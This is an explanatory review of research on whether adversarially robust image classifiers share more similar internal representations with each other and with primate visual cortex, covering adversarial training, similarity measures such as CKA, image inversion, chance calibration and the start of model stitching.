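# Whether adversarially robust neural networks have representations more similar to each other and to brains

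## Adversarial training and the two claims of similarity

An artificial neural network that classifies images computes its answer in layers. Each layer consists of units, whose numerical outputs (activations) feed the next layer, and the last layer gives a score for each class of object. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and training adjusts them until the network labels a large set of example images correctly. Anyone who can run a network trained this way can find changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make the network label it incorrectly.

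Adversarial training counters such altered images by training the network on them. Engineers developed it for security, but it also seems to change the network's internal representations. Several groups have reported that networks trained this way resemble one another more than ordinary networks do, and several have reported that they more closely resemble the visual systems of people and monkeys. Researchers measure similarity differently for these two claims, but both claims rest on an account of what adversarial training removes from a network.

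### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network give a wrong output. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the experimenter allows, and interpreting it requires knowing which norm measures the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an attack may change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing more pixels leaves less budget for each one.

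Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack and the defence as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, which is large when the network's output is far from the label, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss low.

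Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent is used to approximate it. The algorithm starts from a random point within the budget, shifts every pixel by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on single images and found that the different end points had nearly the same loss, which suggests that a single run does about as well as any attack that follows gradients. To train the network, they took ordinary training steps on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

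In their 2017 results, adversarial training improved robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 8 (on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255), accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under the strongest attack. Handwritten digits were easier. A one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy on them from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network kept at least 89.3% against every attack the group tried. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, still describe lower accuracy on ordinary images as the usual result of a larger budget.

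From here on, a robust network is one trained with adversarial training, and a standard network is one trained without it. Robustness is always relative to a perturbation budget and a norm. For example, a network robust to small L2 changes is not guaranteed to resist fog, cropping or a sticker on a road sign.

### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that standard networks are easy to mislead because of the data they are trained on. On their account, photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

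Their definitions make this precise for a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation holds up when an attack does its worst within the budget:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

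A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every γ, including zero. It is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data but can be reversed by a perturbation within the budget.

A made-up example shows how such features come to dominate. Suppose an image has one strong coordinate, always +1 or −1, whose sign matches the label in 95 images out of 100. It also has 1,000 weak coordinates, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise of variance one. Any single weak coordinate is nearly useless, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label in more than 99.9% of images. Training for accuracy will therefore favor the weak coordinates. Now suppose an attack can change each coordinate by up to 0.2 (an L∞ limit). Shifting every weak coordinate by 0.2 against the label moves their average from about 0.1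 times the label to about −0.1 times the label, so a classifier that relies on it is wrong almost every time. The strong coordinate shrinks only from 1 to 0.8 and keeps its sign. A network trained against this attack has to rely on the strong coordinate, so its accuracy is only 95%. This is a small-scale version of the accuracy loss that Mądry and colleagues found.

In the same example, robustness depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Shifting 1,000 coordinates by 0.2 each is a change of size 0.2 in L∞ but 6.3 in L2. Under an L2 budget of 0.2, the attack could lower the average only from 0.1 to about 0.094, so the weak coordinates would together make a robust feature. Whether a pattern is robust therefore depends on the class of attacks, and the definition does not involve human eyesight. Small L2 or L∞ changes correspond only approximately to changes that people fail to notice.

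To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each CIFAR-10 image, picked a target class, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class. Then they relabelled the image with the target, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". When the targets were picked at random, a new network trained on these pairs scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled test images, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the score was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the network would have learned nothing that carries over to ordinary photographs.

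Some of the 63.3% accuracy might come from visible features that the perturbation had nudged slightly towards the target, though Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found it to be small. A second version of the experiment addressed this possibility by giving every image of one class the same wrong target. The visible features then pointed consistently to a wrong answer, so a network that used them would do worse than chance on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

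In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from a random, unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's last layer before the output responded almost as it did to a given training photograph. A training set of such images contains mainly the features the robust network uses. Networks trained on this set in the ordinary way, without adversarial attacks, had good accuracy and considerable robustness on the normal test images. A robust network therefore uses different features from a standard one, and images alone can pass those features on, even to a network with a different architecture.

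Non-robust features do not explain all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that mislead networks without exploiting any generalising feature, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. There are also rival accounts, including the one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). But for the question of similarity, it is enough that standard networks use non-robust features and that adversarial training discourages this.

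### Representations, encoding models and the noise ceiling

Researchers compare a network with another network or a brain by presenting the same inputs to both and recording the responses. A representation is the activations of one layer, or of a population of neurons, over a set of inputs. It is a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit or neuron, so 1,000 images and a layer of 2,048 units give a 1,000 by 2,048 matrix. When two matrices come from the same images, their rows correspond, but their columns don't, because unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in another and the number of units usually differs. A similarity score therefore has to disregard the order of the columns, and most scores also disregard any rotation of the whole space.

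Brains add a further difficulty, because an experimenter usually records from only a small share of the neurons in an area, or from voxels, the small cubes of tissue whose blood oxygen a brain scanner tracks. The usual instrument here is an encoding model: a regression, usually linear, that predicts a neuron's or voxel's response from a network's activations. Let X be the layer's matrix and r the list of one neuron's responses to the same images. Ridge regression, the commonest method, looks for a weight per unit, collected in b, that minimises

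‖r − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

The first term measures the error of the fit, and the second penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, the problem often has no single solution. With 2,048 units and 1,000 images, for example, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and most of them fail on new images. The experimenter tries a range of values for λ and keeps the one that gives the best predictions on images set aside for this purpose.

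The regression is deliberately linear, so that a layer gets credit only for information it already holds in explicit form. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* that one can in principle extract the meaning of a picture from its raw pixels. A flexible enough regression could do this extraction itself, which would make raw pixels look like a good model of high-level vision.

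Neural predictivity is how well an encoding model predicts responses to stimuli held out from fitting. Some researchers report it as a correlation between predicted and measured responses, others as

R² = 1 − ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r − r̄‖²

where r̂ is the prediction and r̄ the neuron's mean response. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and negative values are worse than that.

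No model reaches a score of 1 on real data, because the same picture evokes a different measured response each time. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* attributes this variability to attention, adaptation, breathing, and measurement noise. The noise ceiling is the best score attainable given this variability, and estimating it requires repeated presentations of the same pictures. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes one method, for a scanning dataset with three responses to each picture. The variance of a voxel's responses across repeats of one picture estimates the noise, and the rest of the total variance is signal. If the total variance is 4 and the noise variance is 1, the ceiling for R² is 0.75, and a model with a raw R² of 0.45 has explained 60% of the variance it could. Other groups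 correlate two halves of the recordings, or measure how well other people's brain responses predict a given person's. The corrected score depends on the choice of ceiling, so percentages from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

Corrected scores can be so high that a better network has little room to improve on them. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* fitted an object-classification network to electrode recordings from macaques. The network's best layers reached median corrected correlations of 0.95 in area V4, a middle stage of vision, and 0.88 in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of object vision.

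### Why neither claim implies the other

One claim is that two adversarially robust networks have more similar representations than two standard networks do. Another is that a robust network's representation is more like a brain's than a standard network's is. These claims are separate, though it is easy to conflate them into the idea that networks and brains are converging on one correct way to see. Jones (2022) keeps them apart in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, a general explanation of his group's work on robust networks. The results he presents are all about networks, and he mentions brains at the end as a reason to find those results exciting.

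Adversarial training could make two networks' representations nearly identical without making them more similar to a brain's. The networks share a training set and an attack, neither of which is part of an animal's development.

Networks can also become better at predicting neurons without becoming more similar to each other. Suppose two networks each have two units. The first unit in each follows the same neuron exactly and has variance 1. The second has variance 9 and is uncorrelated with the neuron and with both units of the other network. Given enough images, a regression on either network puts all its weight on the first unit and predicts the neuron perfectly. Yet the networks' linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, is 1/82, or about 0.01. The regression ignores activity that doesn't help predict the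 neuron, whereas CKA weights it by its variance. Adversarial training could therefore make units like the first follow neurons more closely in every network, raising neural predictivity, without making units like the second more similar across networks.

In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) fitted 516 layers from 32 vision networks to recordings from four areas of visual cortex. They broke down each layer's prediction error by its principal directions, the independent axes along which its responses vary. The error along each axis depends on how much of the neural response and how much of the layer's own variance lie along it. Layers with nearly equal total error differed in whether that error was concentrated along a few axes or spread over many. Equal accuracy in predicting brain responses is therefore weak evidence that two networks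 are alike.

The two claims are only partly independent. Under a true distance, such as the misfit that remains after rotating one representation to match the other as closely as possible, two networks that are both very close to the brain must be close to each other. Neural predictivity is not a true distance, because it measures how well a network predicts neural responses but not the reverse.

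The claim about brains usually rests on the observation that people do not notice adversarial perturbations. Human vision therefore presumably makes little use of non-robust features, and a network that does not use them should be a better model of it. But this would not be enough to show that the network and the brain have similar representations, because two systems can ignore the same features and still process the remaining ones differently.

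### Does robustness leave fewer solutions?

The argument that robust networks resemble each other is that robustness limits what they can learn. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, call robust training a "strong prior constraint" on the functions that different architectures can learn. If many solutions classify photographs well but few also withstand attack, then networks of different designs that are trained to withstand attack will end up with one of those few. The modified universality hypothesis is the claim that robust networks trained on one task therefore learn similar representations whatever their architecture. Klabunde and colleagues found in 2025 that it holds better on some datasets than on others. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*,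 independently came to a similar view. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that after adversarial training even the dissimilar ones were insensitive to much the same changes in the input.

The argument is right that the set of weights achieving a given worst-case loss cannot grow as the perturbation budget increases. The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary loss, and a larger budget only gives the attack more options.

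The argument that fewer sets of weights solve the robust task compares robust and standard networks at the same loss, but robust networks do not reach the loss that standard networks reach. In 2017, they classified fewer than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The set of weights that do a hard task moderately well need not be smaller than the set that do an easier task very well. Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness takes much larger networks, because the boundary between classes has to bend around every image's neighbourhood, and a larger network has more ways to do any task. Even if the set were smaller, its solutions need not be closer together, because removing solutions from the middle of a range leaves the rest further apart on average.

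Ilyas and colleagues describe a mechanism that partly answers this. In a simplified problem with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud, they proved that ordinary training recovers the spread of the data, while training against an L2 attack learns a blend of that spread and a round one. The larger the allowed perturbation, the rounder the blend. The round part comes from the attack and would be the same for every network facing it, so the attack itself could make networks more similar. But this problem has a single best solution with or without the attack, so any two learners would agree in either case. The theorem therefore shows what the attack pushes networks toward, but not whether networks that used to differ become more similar.

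Adversarial training can raise similarity by removing non-robust features only if standard networks differ more in those features than in the rest, and there is reason to think they share many of them. A perturbation computed for one network often misleads another trained separately, which Ilyas and colleagues explain by the two having learned similar non-robust features. To test this, they trained five architectures on misleadingly labelled images made with one standard network. The architectures that learned most from those images were the ones most often misled by attacks computed for that network. As a crude illustration, suppose that the similarity of two networks is an average over their features, and that their agreement on robust features is 0.8. Removing the non-robust features then raises similarity if agreement on them is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if agreement is 0.8, and lowers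 it if agreement is 0.9.

Transfer of attacks does not settle which of these is right, because two networks can share the one weak direction an attack needs while differing in most other respects. Transfer is also far from complete. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note that perturbations aimed at one particular wrong class transfer between architectures much less readily than those aimed at any error. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) compared 69 ImageNet networks of similar accuracy and found that the basic type of architecture affected transfer more than any other design choice. If some non-robust features are specific to a type of architecture, removing them would make networks of different types more alike but might have little effect on the similarity of two networks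 of the same type.

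## Comparing the representations and predictions of robust networks

To tell whether adversarial training makes networks more alike, we need to know how similar standard networks already are. *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, by Jones, Springer, Kenyon and Moore, measures this. It first argues that the usual similarity scores make almost any two networks look more alike than they are.

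### Features that occur together

The most widely used score is linear CKA. Let R and R′ be two networks' representations of the same N images, with a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖²_F / ( ‖RᵀR‖_F · ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of R′ᵀR is N times the covariance between a unit of one network and a unit of the other, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances over all such pairs. The denominator scales the result so that a network compared with itself scores 1. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a whole representation leaves the score unchanged. If each network has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units.

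Two units can correlate without responding to the same feature, because the parts of an object usually appear together in photographs. Suppose one network has a single unit that responds to fur, and another has a single unit that responds to ears. Each activation is 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. On pictures of a cat, a dog, a lorry and a ship, both units give (1, 1, −1, −1). R′ᵀR, RᵀR and R′ᵀR′ are then all 4, so CKA is 4²/(4 × 4) = 1, the highest possible score, even though the networks have no features in common.

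### Image inversion

To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used image inversion, the procedure by which Ilyas and colleagues had turned a robust network's features into training images. Let f(x) be the activations of a network's last layer before the output when the input is x. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a target image x at random, and a starting image s from a different class.
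2. Record f(x).
3. Adjust the pixels of s by gradient descent to minimise ‖f(s) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of images, then compute the similarity between this network and a second one on the finished images.

Many different images give nearly the same activations as the target. Gradient descent changes the starting image only in ways that bring f(s) closer to f(x), so it ends at one of these images near the starting image rather than at the target itself. The inverted image therefore has the target's features that the network responds to, and otherwise keeps the starting image's features. The target would also be a perfect solution to step 3, but it would not show which features the network responds to, because it contains all the features that occur together.

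Suppose the starting images in the example are a rabbit for the cat, an aeroplane for the dog, a fox for the lorry and a bicycle for the ship. Inversion through the fur network adds fur to the aeroplane and removes it from the fox. It doesn't change the ears, because they have no effect on the fur unit. The fur values therefore match those of the targets, (1, 1, −1, −1), but the ear values match those of the starting images, (1, −1, 1, −1). R′ᵀR is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so CKA is also 0.

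The method needs a task with more than a few classes. With only two, every starting image would come from the opposite class to its target, so ears and fur would be perfectly negatively correlated. CKA squares the covariances, which removes the sign, so it would return to 1. With ten equally common classes, the negative correlation produces a CKA of only 1/81 for a feature that belongs to one class, and with a thousand classes the effect is negligible.

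The same score appeared independently in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks*, as a measure of the changes that two networks both ignore.

### Similarity rises with robustness

In his general explanation of the work, Jones gives results for nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between architectures was 0.67 on ordinary validation photographs but much lower on inverted images, so a good part of the 0.67 came from features that occur together rather than from features the networks share.

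Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with adversarially trained networks and found that different architectures became more similar as robustness increased. Making one network more robust also made it more similar to networks at all other levels of robustness, including standard networks.

These results led Jones and colleagues to propose the modified universality hypothesis, which they apply to networks that differ in initial weights, training settings and architecture. The original universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020, is that all networks trained on a task learn much the same features, whether or not they are robust. Low similarity scores between standard networks are evidence against it.

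They also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks. A score on inverted images can be asymmetric because it depends on which network the experimenter inverts. A variation on the fur example shows how this might happen. The robust network has one unit, which responds to fur. The standard network has one unit that sums fur and a non-robust feature, a faint texture that accompanies fur in photographs. On ordinary images, the units' activations are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (2, 2, −2, −2), so CKA is 1.

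Inversion through the robust network copies the target's fur but keeps the starting image's texture, which here is (1, −1, 1, −1). The standard unit then gives (2, 0, 0, −2), and CKA is 4²/(4 × 8) = 0.5. Inversion through the standard network reaches the right sum the easiest way, by changing the texture and keeping the starting image's fur. The robust unit then gives (1, −1, 1, −1), the standard unit gives (2, 2, −2, −2), and CKA is 0. The standard network does use the robust feature, but mixes it with a non-robust one. Jones and colleagues similarly describe the representations of robust and standard networks as highly entangled.

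Real inverted images look the way this example suggests. Klabunde and colleagues show some made from a picture of a fish. The ones made with standard networks are almost indistinguishable from the starting image. The ones made with robust networks visibly contain the fish's fins and texture but not its dark background, which the networks presumably did not rely on.

An image inverted through a standard network is close to being an adversarial example, because it looks like one thing and the network represents it as another. A low score between two standard networks therefore partly reflects the fact that targeted adversarial attacks transfer poorly between architectures. Two networks could share most of their features and still score low if gradient descent happens to work through the few they don't share. So although ordinary photographs overstate similarity, inverted images may understate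 it, particularly for standard networks. Some of the rise in scores with robustness could come from that understatement disappearing.

Incomplete inversion has the opposite effect. If the search stops early, the final image is still mostly the starting image and keeps its co-occurring features, so the score moves back towards the score for ordinary photographs. Klabunde and colleagues used three optimization steps per image and kept the best result. The visible fins suggest that inversion through robust networks moved the images at least a good way towards the target.

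### Three more measures and two more datasets

Jones and colleagues relied heavily on CKA and used only ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues asked whether the earlier result depended on either choice, and whether similar representations lead to similar predictions.

They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. For ImageNet1k, the full set of 1,000 classes, they used seven architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They trained all seven on CIFAR-10 and four of them on ImageNet100, which has 100 of those classes. They measured perturbation budgets in the L2 norm. They compared pairs of networks with the same budget and training data, at the last layer before the output. On inverted images, they compared each pair twice, once with each network's images.

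Besides CKA, they used three measures that also disregard rotation, reflection, scale and position, but that react to different kinds of mismatch.

**Procrustes distance** is the misfit that remains after the best rotation:

min over rotations Q of ‖RQ − R′‖_F

Q may include reflections, and if one layer has fewer units than the other, columns of zeros are added to its matrix. Klabunde and colleagues scale both matrices to norm 1 and report (2 − distance)/2 as a similarity. After the best rotation, the distance is at most √2, so unrelated representations score about 0.29 rather than 0. The inverted images in the example with fur and ears, which gave a CKA of 0, would give 0.29 here.

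**Jaccard similarity** compares only each image's nearest neighbours. For each image, it finds the ten other images that each network represents most similarly to it, then divides the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share five images, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Even if they share nine, it is only 9/11, or 0.82. The final score is the average over all images.

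**Representation topology divergence** compares the topology (features such as clusters and loops) of the two sets of points and adds up the strength of the discrepancies. It has no fixed scale, so it can show a trend but not whether two networks are similar in absolute terms.

| Dataset | Architectures | Budgets (L2) | Similarity on ordinary images | Similarity on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
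| ImageNet1k | 7 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 | Rises with the budget on all four measures | Rises |
| ImageNet100 | 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 | High throughout; significant trend only for Jaccard | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | Lower; significant trend only for Jaccard | Rises |

On ImageNet1k, the choice of measure made little difference, although some measures gave lower absolute similarity than Jones and colleagues had reported. Results depended heavily on the dataset. The rise in similarity appears on inverted images in all three datasets, which supports the idea that robust networks come to rely on more similar features, but on ordinary images it is mostly absent outside ImageNet1k.

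The missing trends are not strong evidence. Four architectures make only six pairs per budget, and if standard networks on ImageNet100 already score high, robust ones have little room to score higher. The CIFAR-10 networks also varied widely in accuracy. Without adversarial training, their accuracy ranged from 81.5% for ResNeXt-50 to 94.2% for DenseNet-161, all below what Mądry and colleagues had reached in 2017. At a budget of 1, it ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. Klabunde and colleagues trained these networks with almost the same settings as their ImageNet networks, and those settings probably did not suit all of them. Two networks that differ so much in accuracy might well have dissimilar representations for reasons unrelated to robustness.

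On ImageNet1k, DenseNet-161 with a budget of 1 classified only 13.3% of attacked images correctly, while the other six architectures at that budget managed between 55.7% and 67.4%. It is hardly robust, though it is labeled as robust in the comparison. At a budget of 3, the same architecture reached 62.7%, so this problem does not affect the end of the trend.

### Agreement between predictions falls

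If robust networks were universal in a strict sense, they would also make the same predictions. Klabunde and colleagues used two measures of how similar the networks' predictions are. The agreement rate is the share of images that two networks assign to the same class, whether or not that class is correct. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that two networks give to all the classes, by averaging them and measuring how far each network's probabilities are from the average.

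On ordinary images, the networks' predictions agreed less as robustness rose. The divergence between predictions did not approach zero, and it varied more between pairs of networks at larger perturbation budgets. This was the study's main surprise, because on ImageNet1k the representations that feed into these predictions became more similar as robustness rose. On inverted images, agreement between predictions increased with robustness on both ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10.

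Robust networks may agree less partly because they make more mistakes. Each image has one correct label and 999 incorrect ones, so less accurate networks tend to agree less. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 and the narrower of the two wide networks score 75.8% and 77.0% on ImageNet1k. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 58% of images. At a budget of 3, they score 62.8% and 66.9%, and both would be right on only 42%. The accuracy gap between architectures also widens. Between ResNet-18 and the widest network, it grows from 8 points without adversarial training to 17 at a budget of 3, which lowers their maximum possible agreement from 92% to 83%.

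Klabunde and colleagues found that the networks agreed much less than their accuracy allowed, so the loss of accuracy does not force the networks to disagree as much as they do. But the researchers note that agreement increases with robustness when measured relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values. They give this little weight, because agreement is lowest only when the sets of images that two networks classify correctly overlap as little as possible, which is unlikely.

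The fall in agreement is good evidence against strict universality, which would require robust networks to make the same mistakes too. It is weaker evidence that robust networks reach their predictions in less similar ways than standard networks do, because the two groups differ so much in accuracy.

### Tracing the disagreement to the last layer

Klabunde and colleagues ruled out CKA as the cause of the disagreement, then looked for the cause in the ImageNet1k networks with a budget of 3.

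Two networks' representations could be similar on average but differ on a minority of images, and those images might account for the networks' differing predictions. To check this, Klabunde and colleagues computed similarity separately for the images on which a pair of networks agreed and those on which it disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure were higher on the images where the networks disagreed. Jaccard similarity was lower there, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour in ten. Klabunde and colleagues have no explanation for the higher scores, but dissimilar representations are clearly not the reason for the disagreement.

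That leaves the classification layer, which multiplies the representation by a matrix of weights to get a score for each class. They replaced this layer in each network with a linear probe, a new linear layer that starts with random weights, and trained only the probe for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) on ordinary ImageNet1k images. The networks with probes agreed with each other more than the originals did, and more than the standard networks with their original classification layers, even though they were less accurate and less robust than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement. The only exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose probe performed poorly.

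Two networks can have similar representations and still make different predictions. Suppose each has two units. The first unit is identical in both networks and has variance 9. The second has variance 1 and is unrelated to either unit in the other network. CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, because the shared unit has most of the variance. But if each classification layer chooses between two classes by the sign of its second unit, the networks agree only half the time. If both layers used the sign of the first unit instead, the networks would always agree, even though their representations would be unchanged.

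Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classification layers did not train long enough to converge on a common solution. Earlier work had found that layers closer to the input settle first, so the last layer gets a stable input only near the end of training. However, the experiment does not isolate this cause, because the original layers learned from attacked images and the probes learned from unaltered ones. The probes might agree more because classifying unaltered images is easier, in which case more training would not have made the original layers agree more. Training the probes on attacked images would distinguish the two explanations.

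Either way, the hypothesis needs a further restriction, because robust networks trained on ImageNet1k have similar representations in the last layer before the output but use them differently. Klabunde and colleagues call this partial universality. Findings about one robust network's representation are therefore more likely to apply to other robust networks than findings about its individual decisions.

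### Networks trained with and without labels

All the networks discussed so far learned from labelled images with the same kind of loss. This shared task could make their representations similar, with adversarial training only strengthening the effect. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) varies the training method instead of the architecture.

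They compared supervised learning with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. A contrastive network gets two altered versions of each photograph, such as two crops, and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other photographs. They also tested a supervised form of contrastive learning, which treats all images of a class as versions of one another. Every network was a ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The perturbations in adversarial training had an L∞ norm of at most 8.

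Ghofrani and colleagues then computed CKA between every layer of one network and every layer of another. Networks trained with different methods had similar lower layers but very dissimilar higher ones, and were noticeably more similar when adversarial training was used. They take this as a sign that robust networks converge on a universal set of representations regardless of training method, which would extend the hypothesis of Jones and colleagues.

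Ghofrani and colleagues' evidence that robust networks resemble one another more than standard networks do is rather thin. They present the comparisons between methods as heatmaps, without scores, and they computed them on attacked images. An attack disrupts the higher layers of a standard network. In their own tests, the representations of attacked and unaltered images were very different in standard networks, especially near the output, but similar in robust networks. Two standard networks could therefore agree well on ordinary photographs and still look dissimilar in these heatmaps. Ghofrani and colleagues also found that the layers of a single robust network resemble one another more than those of a standard network do. So if a layer of one robust network matches a layer of another, it will also match the neighbouring layers, and the whole heatmap will look brighter even if corresponding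 layers match no more closely.

Comparing networks on ordinary and inverted images, as Klabunde and colleagues did, would be more informative. It would also show whether networks trained without labels gain as much similarity as networks that share both a task and a loss.

### Similarity by chance

Another weakness of similarity scores, which became the subject of a dispute in 2026, is that unrelated representations score above zero on average. In the example with fur and ears, suppose someone shuffles the four images for one of the networks, so that its response to the cat might be paired with the other network's response to the ship. With so few images, a third of the possible shuffles give a CKA of 1 and the rest give 0, so the average is 1/3.

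*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA expected by chance grows roughly as the number of units divided by the number of images. The expected chance overlap between lists of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) for n images, regardless of layer width. Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which will be higher by chance when there are more layers.

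They proposed to calibrate every score by shuffling. One computes the score again after each of, say, 200 random shuffles of the images in one network, and takes as a threshold τ the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

for a raw score s whose maximum is 1. A raw score of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.5, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. If the study reports the best match over all layers, the shuffled scores have to be best matches too.

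Gröger and colleagues applied this to the platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks converge on a common representation as they grow larger and more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that more capable models increasingly represent the same inputs as close to each other, but that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs also becomes more similar.

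Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. Their argument starts from an exact formula for the average CKA over all shuffles of m images:

chance CKA = √(P₁ P₂) / (m − 1)

P₁ and P₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The effective dimension equals the number of units if activity varies equally in all directions and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. When a study takes the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest effective dimension tend to determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. If effective dimension grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with size from upward (0.68) to downward (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead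 fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They consider overall convergence an open question.

Neither side of this dispute addressed robustness, and none of the models that Gröger and colleagues list had adversarial training. Klabunde and colleagues did not calibrate their scores by shuffling, but we can work out how much the objection could affect those scores. They compared one layer chosen in advance, so there was no best match to inflate. They also used the same architectures at every budget, apart from a few gaps, so layer width cannot explain a rise in scores from one budget to the next. For ImageNet1k, they inverted 10,000 images. With that many images and two layers of 2,048 units, the size of ResNet-50's, the formula gives a chance CKA of at most 0.20. It would be that high only if activity varied equally in all 2,048 directions,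 which is unlikely in a trained network.

A change in effective dimension could still distort the trend. If adversarial training raises it, the chance level rises with the budget, and some of the apparent convergence is an artefact. If adversarial training lowers it, as one might expect from a method that removes features, the raw scores understate the convergence. Shuffling the images at each budget would settle this without any new training.

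Jaccard similarity hardly needs the correction for chance, because two unrelated lists of ten neighbours among 10,000 images share only 0.01 neighbours on average. Chance therefore cannot account for the rise on ImageNet1k. Jaccard was also the only measure with a significant trend on ordinary images from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10. This may be the same pattern that Gröger and colleagues found in larger models, where neighbours became similar across networks before the overall arrangement did. Shi and colleagues point out that stretching the distances in a representation without changing their order keeps all the neighbours the same but can lower CKA considerably. Two robust networks could thus place the same photographs closest together and differ mainly in how far apart they place the rest.

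## Exchanging parts, images and attacks between networks

The networks that Klabunde and colleagues compared had similar representations but made different predictions. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that one network could use what another has learned. A more direct test is to give one network something from another, such as its early layers, images made with it, or attacks computed against it, and check the output.

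### Joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another

In model stitching, an experimenter cuts two trained networks and joins the early layers of one (the front network, f) to the late layers of the other (the end network, g). The halves rarely fit as they are, because a unit in one network has no counterpart in the other. A small stitching layer T therefore goes between them, and for an image x the stitched network computes

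g_late( T( f_early(x) ) )

Training adjusts only T and leaves the weights of both halves fixed. This layer is an affine map, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In a convolutional network, T applies the same map at every position in the image, so it can recombine the features at one position but cannot move information between positions. As in an encoding model, the map needs to be simple because a flexible enough T could do much of the classification itself.

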